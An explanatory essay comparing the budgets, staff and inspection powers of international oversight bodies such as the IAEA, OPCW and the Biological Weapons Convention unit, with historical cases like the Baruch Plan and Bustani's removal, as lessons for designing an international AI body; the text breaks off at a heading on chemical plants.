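# Why international bodies that oversee dangerous technologies lack resources, and what that means for AI

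## The oversight bodies and their budgets, staff and powers

An international oversight body is an organisation or office that administers a treaty on a dangerous technology. Some send inspectors into nuclear and chemical plants, while others organise meetings, collect national reports and answer questions from governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions. A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva serves the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972.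 The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi serves the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Diplomats and arms control experts often complain that the international bodies overseeing dangerous technologies lack the resources for their work. This now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people who want an international AI body take the existing ones as models. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), for example, proposes an AI treaty organisation with the institutional form of the OPCW and a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. A new body may inherit the weaknesses of those it copies, so its designers need to know which bodies lack resources, and which resources they lack. The bodies' budgets differ enormously, from the IAEA's regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026 to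 little more than $2 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### How a treaty comes to have an oversight body

Many treaties have no oversight body, because states can check on each other directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement at Votkinsk lasted thirteen years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral treaties used this kind of mutual inspection 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, which is slightly less than half but about ten times the bilateral rate. A hundred governments would struggle to coordinate the visits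 that two can manage, and a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politics.

Negotiators who want an institution can write one into the treaty, as they did with the OPCW, or give the work to an existing organisation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA the job of checking every member state without nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so its signatories work through a preparatory commission that builds and runs the monitoring network. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no international organisation, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The parties created the unit in 2006, 31 years after the treaty took effect, and placed it inside the UN's disarmament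 office, although they pay for it themselves.

The larger bodies have a conference of all members, a smaller council that meets more often, and a permanent staff, called the secretariat, under a director general. The budget passes through all three. At the IAEA, the 35-state Board of Governors examines the draft budget and makes a recommendation to the General Conference, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. The OPCW's Director-General drafts a two-year programme and budget, which goes to the Executive Council and then to the Conference of the States Parties for adoption.

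The biological convention has no standing council. Its parties meet for three days a year under a consensus rule, so any one of them can block a decision. In December 2025, 119 delegations met in Geneva but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They adopted their report on the first of the three planned days. The report set dates for 2026 but contained no decision on money, although budgetary matters were on the agenda.

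### Where the money comes from

These bodies get most of their regular income from assessed contributions, the yearly sums that each member must pay under an agreed scale. The scales largely follow the one for the United Nations' own budget, which depends mainly on national income, so a few rich or very large countries pay most of the bill. The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's budget, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Almost two-thirds of the parties to the biological convention pay less than $1,000 a year, and many poorer ones pay less than $100, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

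Members also decide how fast a budget may grow. Under zero real growth, it rises only with inflation. Under zero nominal growth, it stays fixed in cash, and inflation reduces what it buys. The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but the members settled on zero nominal growth. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the lost price adjustment at 3.8% a year, or €51.0 million over the two years.

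Extrabudgetary funding consists of voluntary payments on top of the regular budget, often for a purpose that the donor chooses. This is why the IAEA has two different headline figures for 2026. The larger one, a "total budget" of €758.9 million, consists of the €442.1 million regular budget, €129.1 million for a programme that helps developing countries use nuclear technology, and €187.6 million for activities that the agency wants to carry out but has no money for. The agency is therefore asking donors for a quarter of the total, and without that quarter the figure is about €571 million.

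Voluntary contributions can keep a body running when its members refuse to raise their dues. The European Union has given over €14 million to support the biological convention since 2006, mostly for training and other help to developing countries, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. That is between seven and eight times the convention's current annual budget. But donors choose what to support, and extrabudgetary funding can give them disproportionate influence over the IAEA's priorities and dilute its neutrality, according to the article on nuclear-news. The OPCW depends on voluntary contributions for some of its most political work. Its members decided in November 2025 that they should be the main source of funding for the mission in Syria, "insofar as sustainable".

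An assessed contribution is a legal obligation, but no one can force a government to pay it. The IAEA's only penalty is that members more than two years behind lose their vote. A state can pay many months late every year without reaching that point. Until contributions arrive, a secretariat covers its spending from a reserve called a working capital fund. The budget decision of the OPCW (2025) sets a target of €8 million to €9 million for this reserve, enough for five or six weeks of spending.

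Contributions that arrive late are also less useful than those paid on time. The OPCW had €3.4 million left over from its 2023 accounts that it had been unable to use that year. Such balances come mostly from contributions that arrive too late to spend. In November 2025 the members moved about half of the money into a fund for cybersecurity and the physical security of the organisation's buildings. That may well have been a sensible use, but it was not the programme members had voted to fund in 2023.

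### What verification and inspection involve

Verification means checking whether states keep a treaty. It usually starts with a government declaring what material it has, where it is, and what it is used for. Inspectors then check the declaration. At a nuclear power plant, according to IAEA inspector Pablo Alvarez Casado, they find out how much nuclear material is there and what the operator is doing with it, and compare that with what the state declared. New inspectors are typically engineers, chemists or physicists with experience of the nuclear industry, and they begin with about four months of training. Cameras and seals help monitor the material between visits. The IAEA calls the whole system of accounts, instruments and visits "safeguards".

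A routine inspection is a planned visit to a site that a state has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state demands to a site in another, whether or not the site has been declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows both, but no state has yet requested a challenge inspection. Governments also watch each other with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known in arms control treaties as national technical means. These do not appear in any oversight body's budget, so that budget understates how much checking goes on.

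The biological convention has almost none of this. Its parties exchange yearly reports on topics including laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) calls these confidence-building measures "the sole reporting mechanism under the Convention". The most parties to file in any full year up to 2025 was 113 out of 189. The unit receives the reports but has no right to check them by visiting laboratories. A party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

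Published counts of IAEA inspectors differ by a factor of three. The article on nuclear-news gives "some 800", the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, and the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* gives about 275. The Bulletin also explains most of the difference, since the agency's Department of Safeguards has around 870 staff, and the 275 are the core group who regularly go out to sites.

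Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 51 days each if there are 275 inspectors, which is plausible for a job that also involves travel, preparation and writing reports, but less than 18 days each if there are 800. So the figure of 800 almost certainly covers most of the department, including people who analyse data and look after equipment, and the 350 probably includes officials who travel less often. Here, "inspector" means someone who regularly goes to sites to do verification work, and the IAEA has about 275 of them.

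### The five bodies side by side

In the table, ≈ marks a rough figure for the mid-2020s, not one taken from a published budget. These figures are good enough for comparing orders of magnitude but not for anything more precise.

| Body | Regular budget | Total budget | Staff | Inspectors | Sites covered | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1M (2026) | €758.9M (2026), of which €187.6M still to raise | about 2,560 (older count) | about 275 (2022) | over 1,300 (2024) | Yes, under safeguards agreements with states |
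| OPCW | €82.9M (2026) | €82.9M plus voluntary funds | ≈500 | about 100 (2026) | ≈5,000 industrial sites | Yes, routine and challenge inspections |
| CTBTO | ≈$130M | ≈$130M plus voluntary funds | ≈300 | no standing inspectors | 337 monitoring facilities | Only once the treaty enters into force |
| BWC Implementation Support Unit | $2.1M (2024), for the whole convention | $2.1M plus voluntary funds | 4 posts (2025) | 0 | 0 | None |
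| Ozone Secretariat | ≈$6M | ≈$6M; aid to countries comes from a separate fund | ≈20 | 0 | 0; collects national data | None |

The IAEA staff figure comes from *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021), a profile by the American non-profit NTI. The figure has not changed between editions for years. The four posts in Geneva are those the parties agreed on in 2022. Five officials and an intern served the December 2025 meeting, so the actual staff can be slightly larger.

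At $1.15 to the euro, the IAEA's regular budget is about 240 times that of the biological convention, and the OPCW's is about 45 times. The IAEA is a little over five times the size of the OPCW in both budget and staff. Comparing the IAEA with the biological convention this way is somewhat unfair, because verification takes only €171.4 million of the IAEA's regular budget, or 39% of its operating part. The rest pays for work on nuclear power, medicine, farming and safety, and for administration. The IAEA's spending on verification alone is still about 94 times the biological convention's entire budget, but the usual comparison of full budgets overstates the gap by a factor of two and a half.

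Dividing the three budgets by membership changes their relative sizes little, since nearly every country belongs to each treaty. The IAEA's regular budget comes to about €2.5 million for each of its 180 members, the OPCW's to about €430,000 for each of 193, and the biological convention's to about $11,000 for each of 189.

The IAEA's verification budget is about five times the OPCW's, but some twenty times as large per site. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, more than two per site, and its verification budget works out at about €130,000 a site. The OPCW has €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and approval for 210 industrial inspections. With around 5,000 sites open to inspection, it has less than €7,000 for each and can visit about one in 24 a year. The CTBTO has more than either, with nearly $400,000 for each of its 337 facilities,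 but these are sensors and laboratories in its own network, not places it inspects.

The ranking reverses again when verification spending is divided by the number of visits. The OPCW spends about €158,000 per industrial inspection, and the IAEA about €57,000 per field activity. Neither figure is the actual cost of a visit. The OPCW's includes verification work other than industrial inspections, and one IAEA "activity" may be much smaller than one OPCW inspection. Still, the OPCW looks poorly funded for its number of sites but well funded for its number of visits, so people could choose whichever measure supports their argument.

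### Three conditions behind the word "underresourced"

A body is underresourced when it has too little money, staff or legal power for the tasks its treaty or members have given it. This can happen in different ways, which need different remedies.

Some bodies are small because states designed them that way. The biological unit is the clearest case. Its parties asked for help with meetings, reports and recruitment of new members, and provided a handful of officials to do it. The unit mainly lacks power. More money would pay for more workshops and perhaps better handling of the yearly reports, but not for inspections, because no one has given the unit the right to inspect. The Ozone Secretariat is also small by design. Its members ask it to organise meetings and handle data, so its size alone is not evidence that it is short of anything.

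The IAEA, by contrast, has real powers and a large staff, but its members hold the budget down while its work grows. Twenty countries have joined in the last ten years, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025 according to the IAEA (2025), and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high. The cash budget for 2026 is the same as for 2025. The OPCW has a milder version of the same problem. Its verification budget rises by about 3% between 2026 and 2027, while the number of approved industrial inspections rises by 15%, from 210 to 241.

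Members also fail to pay budgets they have approved. The IAEA also has this problem, in its most acute form. In the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, a statement on the agency's finances in 2026, EU governments expressed alarm that it had only enough cash to operate until mid-August. At the OPCW, 32 states, about one member in six, were in arrears in November 2025. Raising the budget of such a body does little if the largest contributors withhold the increase along with the rest of what they owe.

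The CTBTO has a substantial budget and a working network, but it has no right to send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion unless the treaty enters into force. The claim that oversight bodies lack resources is strongest for the IAEA, where payments fall short of the budget and the budget falls short of the tasks. It is partly true of the OPCW. The biological unit and the CTBTO mainly lack legal power, and the case that the Ozone Secretariat lacks resources is weak.

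One explanation for this pattern is that powerful states prefer weak oversight, and give a body money and authority only as far as its work suits them. Another is that states build strong bodies only where inspections can work. Inspectors can measure uranium and count missiles, but a laboratory that makes vaccines may look much like one that makes weapons. A third is that limits on budget growth and unpaid dues can weaken a body even when its members value its work. Some people dispute that these bodies are under-resourced, arguing that a small secretariat can be enough if the treaty gives states good reasons to comply and leaves most of the work to others.

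## The view that powerful states prefer weak oversight

On this view, oversight bodies are weak because the states that lead in a dangerous technology want them to be weak. These states have the most to lose from strict controls, and they usually help write those controls. They limit a body's mandate, keep control of its leadership and budget, and protect their own most valuable sites from its inspectors.

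This view draws on realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by power and rivalry. No world government exists to enforce agreements, so realists expect states to guard their own capabilities and distrust any institution that might limit them. Many realists doubt that international institutions matter much. They think a body looks strong only where powerful states would have acted the same way without it.

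### What states give away when they delegate

Scholars of delegation take institutions more seriously, but they also start from the states' wish for control. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority" from a principal to an agent, which the principal can take back. In an international body, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is the agent. The members worry that the secretariat will do too little or follow its own policy instead of theirs, so they choose its leaders carefully, monitor its work and threaten penalties.

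An agent's autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after all this, and it can be small even when the agent's formal powers are large. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. The inspectors could decide which sites to visit and how to collect evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

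Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation more broadly, to include authority that states give to a council or conference of other states. Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation to independent officials from "pooling", in which states agree to decide jointly. A powerful state can therefore lose control to independent officials or to a majority of other governments. It may accept this risk because a neutral body makes promises more credible and supplies information that states would not otherwise share.

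Hawkins and colleagues predict that states will delegate less when they want different things, or when the voting rules do not match the distribution of power. This claim is more careful than the view that powerful states always want weak bodies, and it better fits the first attempt at nuclear oversight.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March its State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report argued that a treaty merely outlawing the bomb offered "little hope" of security, and proposed an international agency to take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and leave the rest to governments and private researchers. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of this plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission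 on 14 June 1946.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The Authority would manage every plant that produced dangerous quantities of fissile material, own what the plants made, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and other safer facilities under licence from the Authority.

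This would have made inspection much easier. Today's inspectors have to work out whether a lawful plant is being misused, whereas under Baruch's plan any dangerous plant that did not belong to the Authority would have been illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. He also wanted quick punishment, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months. The permanent members of the Security Council would therefore have lost their veto over penalties for nuclear violations.

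The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after states had agreed on a system of control and put it into operation. It would release its nuclear knowledge in stages.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Within a week its representative, Andrei Gromyko, put forward an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks (Smith 1946, telegram *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*). On 24 July he rejected the American plan at a closed UN meeting. The plan's new authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States could count on the majority, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021).

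Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. The American proposal would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. Better terms might not have produced an agreement. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

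The Baruch Plan fits poorly with the view that powerful states prefer weak oversight, because the United States, then the strongest state in the world, proposed a body with more power than any oversight body has had since. Defenders of the view can reply that the terms would have preserved the American lead for years. That is true, but the United States was also offering to give up that lead eventually. The plan's failure fits the prediction by Hawkins and colleagues well, since the two main powers wanted different things and the voting rule would have left one of them in a permanent minority.

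The next American proposal was much more modest. President Eisenhower called for an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, by which time the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. The IAEA opened in 1957 to inspect civilian nuclear programmes and promote peaceful uses, as Di Sario (2026) recounts in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. It runs no reactors or enrichment plants and has no monopoly on weapons research. It reports any violations it finds to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

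### Different rules for the strongest states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five have "voluntary offer" agreements, which let them choose which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA and later withdraw material from safeguards.

The agency can conclude very little about the five states, because they picked the facilities and their agreements do not cover their weapons programmes. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it reported that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in these states had stayed in peaceful use or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have a third kind of agreement that covers only particular facilities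 and materials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such classes of member, and its inspectors have the same rights everywhere. But the law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention created some exceptions. It lets the President refuse any inspection in the United States that might threaten national security, and one provision, *22 USC 6724*, forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad.

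Congress wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the convention's basic premises, and that other countries might copy the exception. This exception is better evidence that powerful states prefer weak oversight than the nuclear treaty is. The nuclear treaty openly exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards, and other governments accepted this when they joined. Congress, however, gave the United States an exception that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not contain.

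A powerful state can also restrict a body's mandate before the body starts work. The Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020, has terms of reference that rule out developing "high-level AI norms or policy". The first Trump administration demanded this restriction, according to Backovsky and Bryson in *Going Nuclear?*. For at least three years, the steering committee chose to interpret the clause broadly and barred its experts from studying the governance of AI, which outsiders had thought was the purpose of the partnership.

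### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW is the clearest example of a powerful state controlling a body's leadership. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, the members re-elected him by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. US Secretary of State Colin Powell praised the organisation's work in a letter to him in early 2001.

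A year later the United States tried to remove him. In January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him, and on 28 February they told him to resign, according to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). He refused. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. The motion needed the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members and failed, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions.

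The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, where the motion needed only two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions did not count. On 22 April 2002 it passed by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002). The 48 states were 87% of those voting but only a third of the organisation's 145 members.

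The American case against Bustani was mainly about management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the US representative, Mahley (2002), accused him of overspending, arbitrary staffing decisions and contempt for the Executive Council. Mahley also revealed a private message in which Bustani offered to appoint an American of Washington's choice as deputy director if the United States dropped the special session. Bustani sent it on 5 April, the same day he wrote to all the member governments that he would give no special treatment to large contributors.

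In his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani told the Conference that his real offence was treating all members equally. He said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had tried to bring Iraq into the convention as his mandate required. He blamed the OPCW's financial problems on three years of inadequate budgets and on members that paid late, and said the auditors had found nothing wrong.

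He later said that the United States removed him because inspections in Iraq would have undermined its argument for war. John Bolton, who led the US campaign against him, has always denied this. But Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen, said that the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to a 2005 Associated Press investigation in the Sun Journal. Another former US official, Ralph Earle, said that people in Bolton's bureau were unhappy with what they saw as mismanagement.

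Some independent observers also thought the organisation was badly run. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), Trevor Findlay, who directed the London research centre VERTIC, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also criticised the OPCW's management and transparency. Concerns about management and about Iraq probably both motivated the campaign. The complaints about management had some basis, and Bohlen's account is hard to explain if Iraq played no part.

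The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and threatened to stop. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, diplomats said it had warned that Japan and others could do the same, and the United States and Japan together paid almost half the budget. Bustani pointed out that the United States had already paid half of its €12 million contribution for the year, so only €6 million was immediately at risk. "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" he asked. After the vote, a US official indicated that Washington would speed up payment of what it still owed, according to the Arms Control Association.

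The day after the vote, the United States explained how it saw the Director-General's job. *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (Mahley, 2002) compared the member states to shareholders and said that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure". It said he should show creativity and broad vision but should not "push the boundaries" on controversial issues. This is very close to the relationship between principal and agent in delegation theory.

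Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, the tribunal ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that the dismissal was unlawful. The judges called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and said that member states could not dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked. They said that even if he had been accused of grave misconduct, he would have had a right to defend himself before an impartial body. They awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages, but did not decide whether the United States had misused its power.

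The ruling gives future directors some legal protection, but it came fifteen months after the vote. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new Director-General.

### When powerful states want strong oversight

Powerful states have also helped inspectors do very intrusive work. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors found nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and blew up entire factories. The United States, Britain, France and Germany gave them excellent intelligence, a former inspector recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq*. In November 2025 the United States asked the IAEA's board to give the agency a "clear and comprehensive mandate" in Iran (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

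Powerful states want strong oversight of others and weak oversight of themselves, so it is wrong to say simply that they prefer weak oversight. They will build and pay for a strong body when they fear that other countries will acquire a weapon and when inspections will place little burden on them at home. They will resist when inspectors would have equal access to their own military or commercial secrets. The American rejection in 2001 of an inspection protocol for biological weapons may be an example.

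This version can easily become too flexible, since anyone can explain a strong body by saying that the great powers wanted it and a weak one by saying that they did not. To test the view, one has to establish what the leading states feared and stood to lose before looking at the body they created. Evidence against the view would include those states accepting equal inspections at sites they wanted to keep secret, or a body defying its most powerful member without losing its leader or its funding.

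The first has happened only in part. The United States let Soviet inspectors live beside a missile plant in Utah, but this was a trade between equals that involved no international body. It also opened its chemical weapons sites to the OPCW, but the inspectors were overseeing the destruction of weapons it no longer wanted. Congress had ordered most of them destroyed in 1985, long before the treaty.

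The IAEA is a better counterexample. Backovsky and Bryson recount that in 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bustani had been removed only a year earlier, under the same US administration and also over Iraq. But ElBaradei kept his job and was still leading the agency when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. The United States has a lot of power over these bodies, but it does not always decide who runs them.

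Weaker states also resist inspection. An additional protocol to a safeguards agreement gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no such protocol in force in June 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among them. All five nuclear-weapon states had protocols in force, though on easier terms. The preferences of powerful states therefore cannot fully explain why inspectors lack access.

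The view also does not easily explain why the United States withheld dues from the IAEA in 2026 while it was worried about Iran. If powerful states pay for oversight when they want others watched, the United States should have been funding the agency generously.

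## The view that technology decides what can be overseen

Some scholars think that whether states accept oversight depends more on the technology than on power. On their view, states build strong oversight bodies where inspectors can detect cheating without learning too many other secrets. Elsewhere the bodies stay weak or are never created, whichever country leads. In 1997, for example, the United States joined a treaty that opened its chemical plants to international inspectors, but in 2001 it rejected inspections for biological weapons. By then it had a different president, but it was as powerful as before.

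### Enough access, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. A state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by admitting inspectors from the other side, but those inspectors see other things too. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

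A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors get enough access to make cheating not worth the risk. The security requirement is that they don't learn so much that their own government would do better to break the deal, either by attacking or by starting an arms race with the advantage it has gained.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a state gains 40 points if it arms in secret without being caught and loses 60 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 40(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or 40 − 100*p*. Cheating has no expected gain once *p* reaches 40%.

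The inspecting state gets 50 points from keeping the deal. Its payoff from attacking depends on what its inspectors have learned. If they need to visit only civilian plants, attacking is worth 20 + 50*p*. If they have to visit military bases, they learn more, and attacking is worth 20 + 100*p*.

| Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Value of attacking after visits to civilian plants | Value of attacking after visits to military bases |
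|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | −10 | 45 | 70 |
| 60% | −20 | 50 | 80 |
| 70% | −30 | 55 | 90 |

The two states can agree on inspections of civilian plants if the chance of detecting cheating is between 40% and 60%. They cannot agree on inspections of military bases, because at a 30% chance of detection the inspected state still gains by cheating, and above 30% the inspecting state does better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Sending more inspectors would make an attack more attractive. But if the inspecting state's own satellites gave it a 45% chance of detection, the two could agree even about the bases, because no inspector would have to go inside.

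In the full model, the two states bargain repeatedly, and the inspecting state can reward compliance with part of what both save by not arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They leave out the cost of inspections because they consider it usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war.

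If that last assumption is right, states do not refuse inspections to save money, and a tiny budget like the biological convention's is a result of limited access, not its cause. The model can therefore explain why a body has no right to inspect, but not why members let a body that has this right run short of cash, as they did with the IAEA in 2026.

The historical evidence comes mainly from cases where agreement failed. In the 1990s the United States wanted very intrusive inspections in Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and Iraq obstructed visits to it and to the presidential palaces. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended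 its programmes by 1996.

Between the world wars, the naval treaties of Washington and London limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. The British government refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have seen how few weapons it had, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about "the bareness of the cupboard".

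A neutral body could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying and keeping everything else confidential. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep their secrets from each other. Iraq had good reason to doubt that the UN inspectors could keep its secrets. On this account, an oversight body needs a reputation for confidentiality at least as much as it needs money.

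### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on which technologies make this trade-off severe. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes a technology by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Size, production methods, places of deployment and the time needed to convert one use into the other all affect it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

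Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if its integration is high, they learn more about other things when they do. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these variables. Their main results are below.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements face few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
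| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements need close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The one arms control agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Events in 1979 are unusually good evidence for their account. In June, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles, though they had spent the previous year failing to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The governments and their rivalry were the same in both negotiations. But missiles in underground silos no longer looked much like space rockets, while a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

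The comparison between chemistry and biology is less convincing. Vaynman and Volpe say that specialised military units handle both kinds of weapon and that both civilian industries are ubiquitous. Yet they count chemistry as a technology with few uses, because of its small military role, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The two do differ, for example in the microscopic size of many biological agents, but such differences affect distinguishability, not integration. Chemical weapons have a strong oversight body and biological weapons do not, so much of the account's success depends on this classification.

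### Nuclear material

A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors cannot learn much from the building. But they can measure the material, since uranium and plutonium are radioactive and heavy, and relatively few facilities handle them. The IAEA's inspectors work rather like auditors. They start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with the stock at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

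If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA judges whether such a gap matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

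This works well at small plants and badly at very large ones. Suppose a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it with an error of 1%. The error is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not reveal the loss of one bomb's worth, so inspectors also use cameras and seals, and draw up more frequent balances for smaller parts of the plant.

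States can tolerate these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their defences. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They mentioned no danger to the country's armed forces, and they thought inspections would help convince Moscow that Germany was not building a bomb.

Turning the material into a weapon is much harder to monitor. A state can do that work quickly, on a small scale and at any of its military bases, where it may look like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted an agreement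 that covered the bases, since visits to them could have helped the United States choose targets.

### Chemical plants and stockpiles

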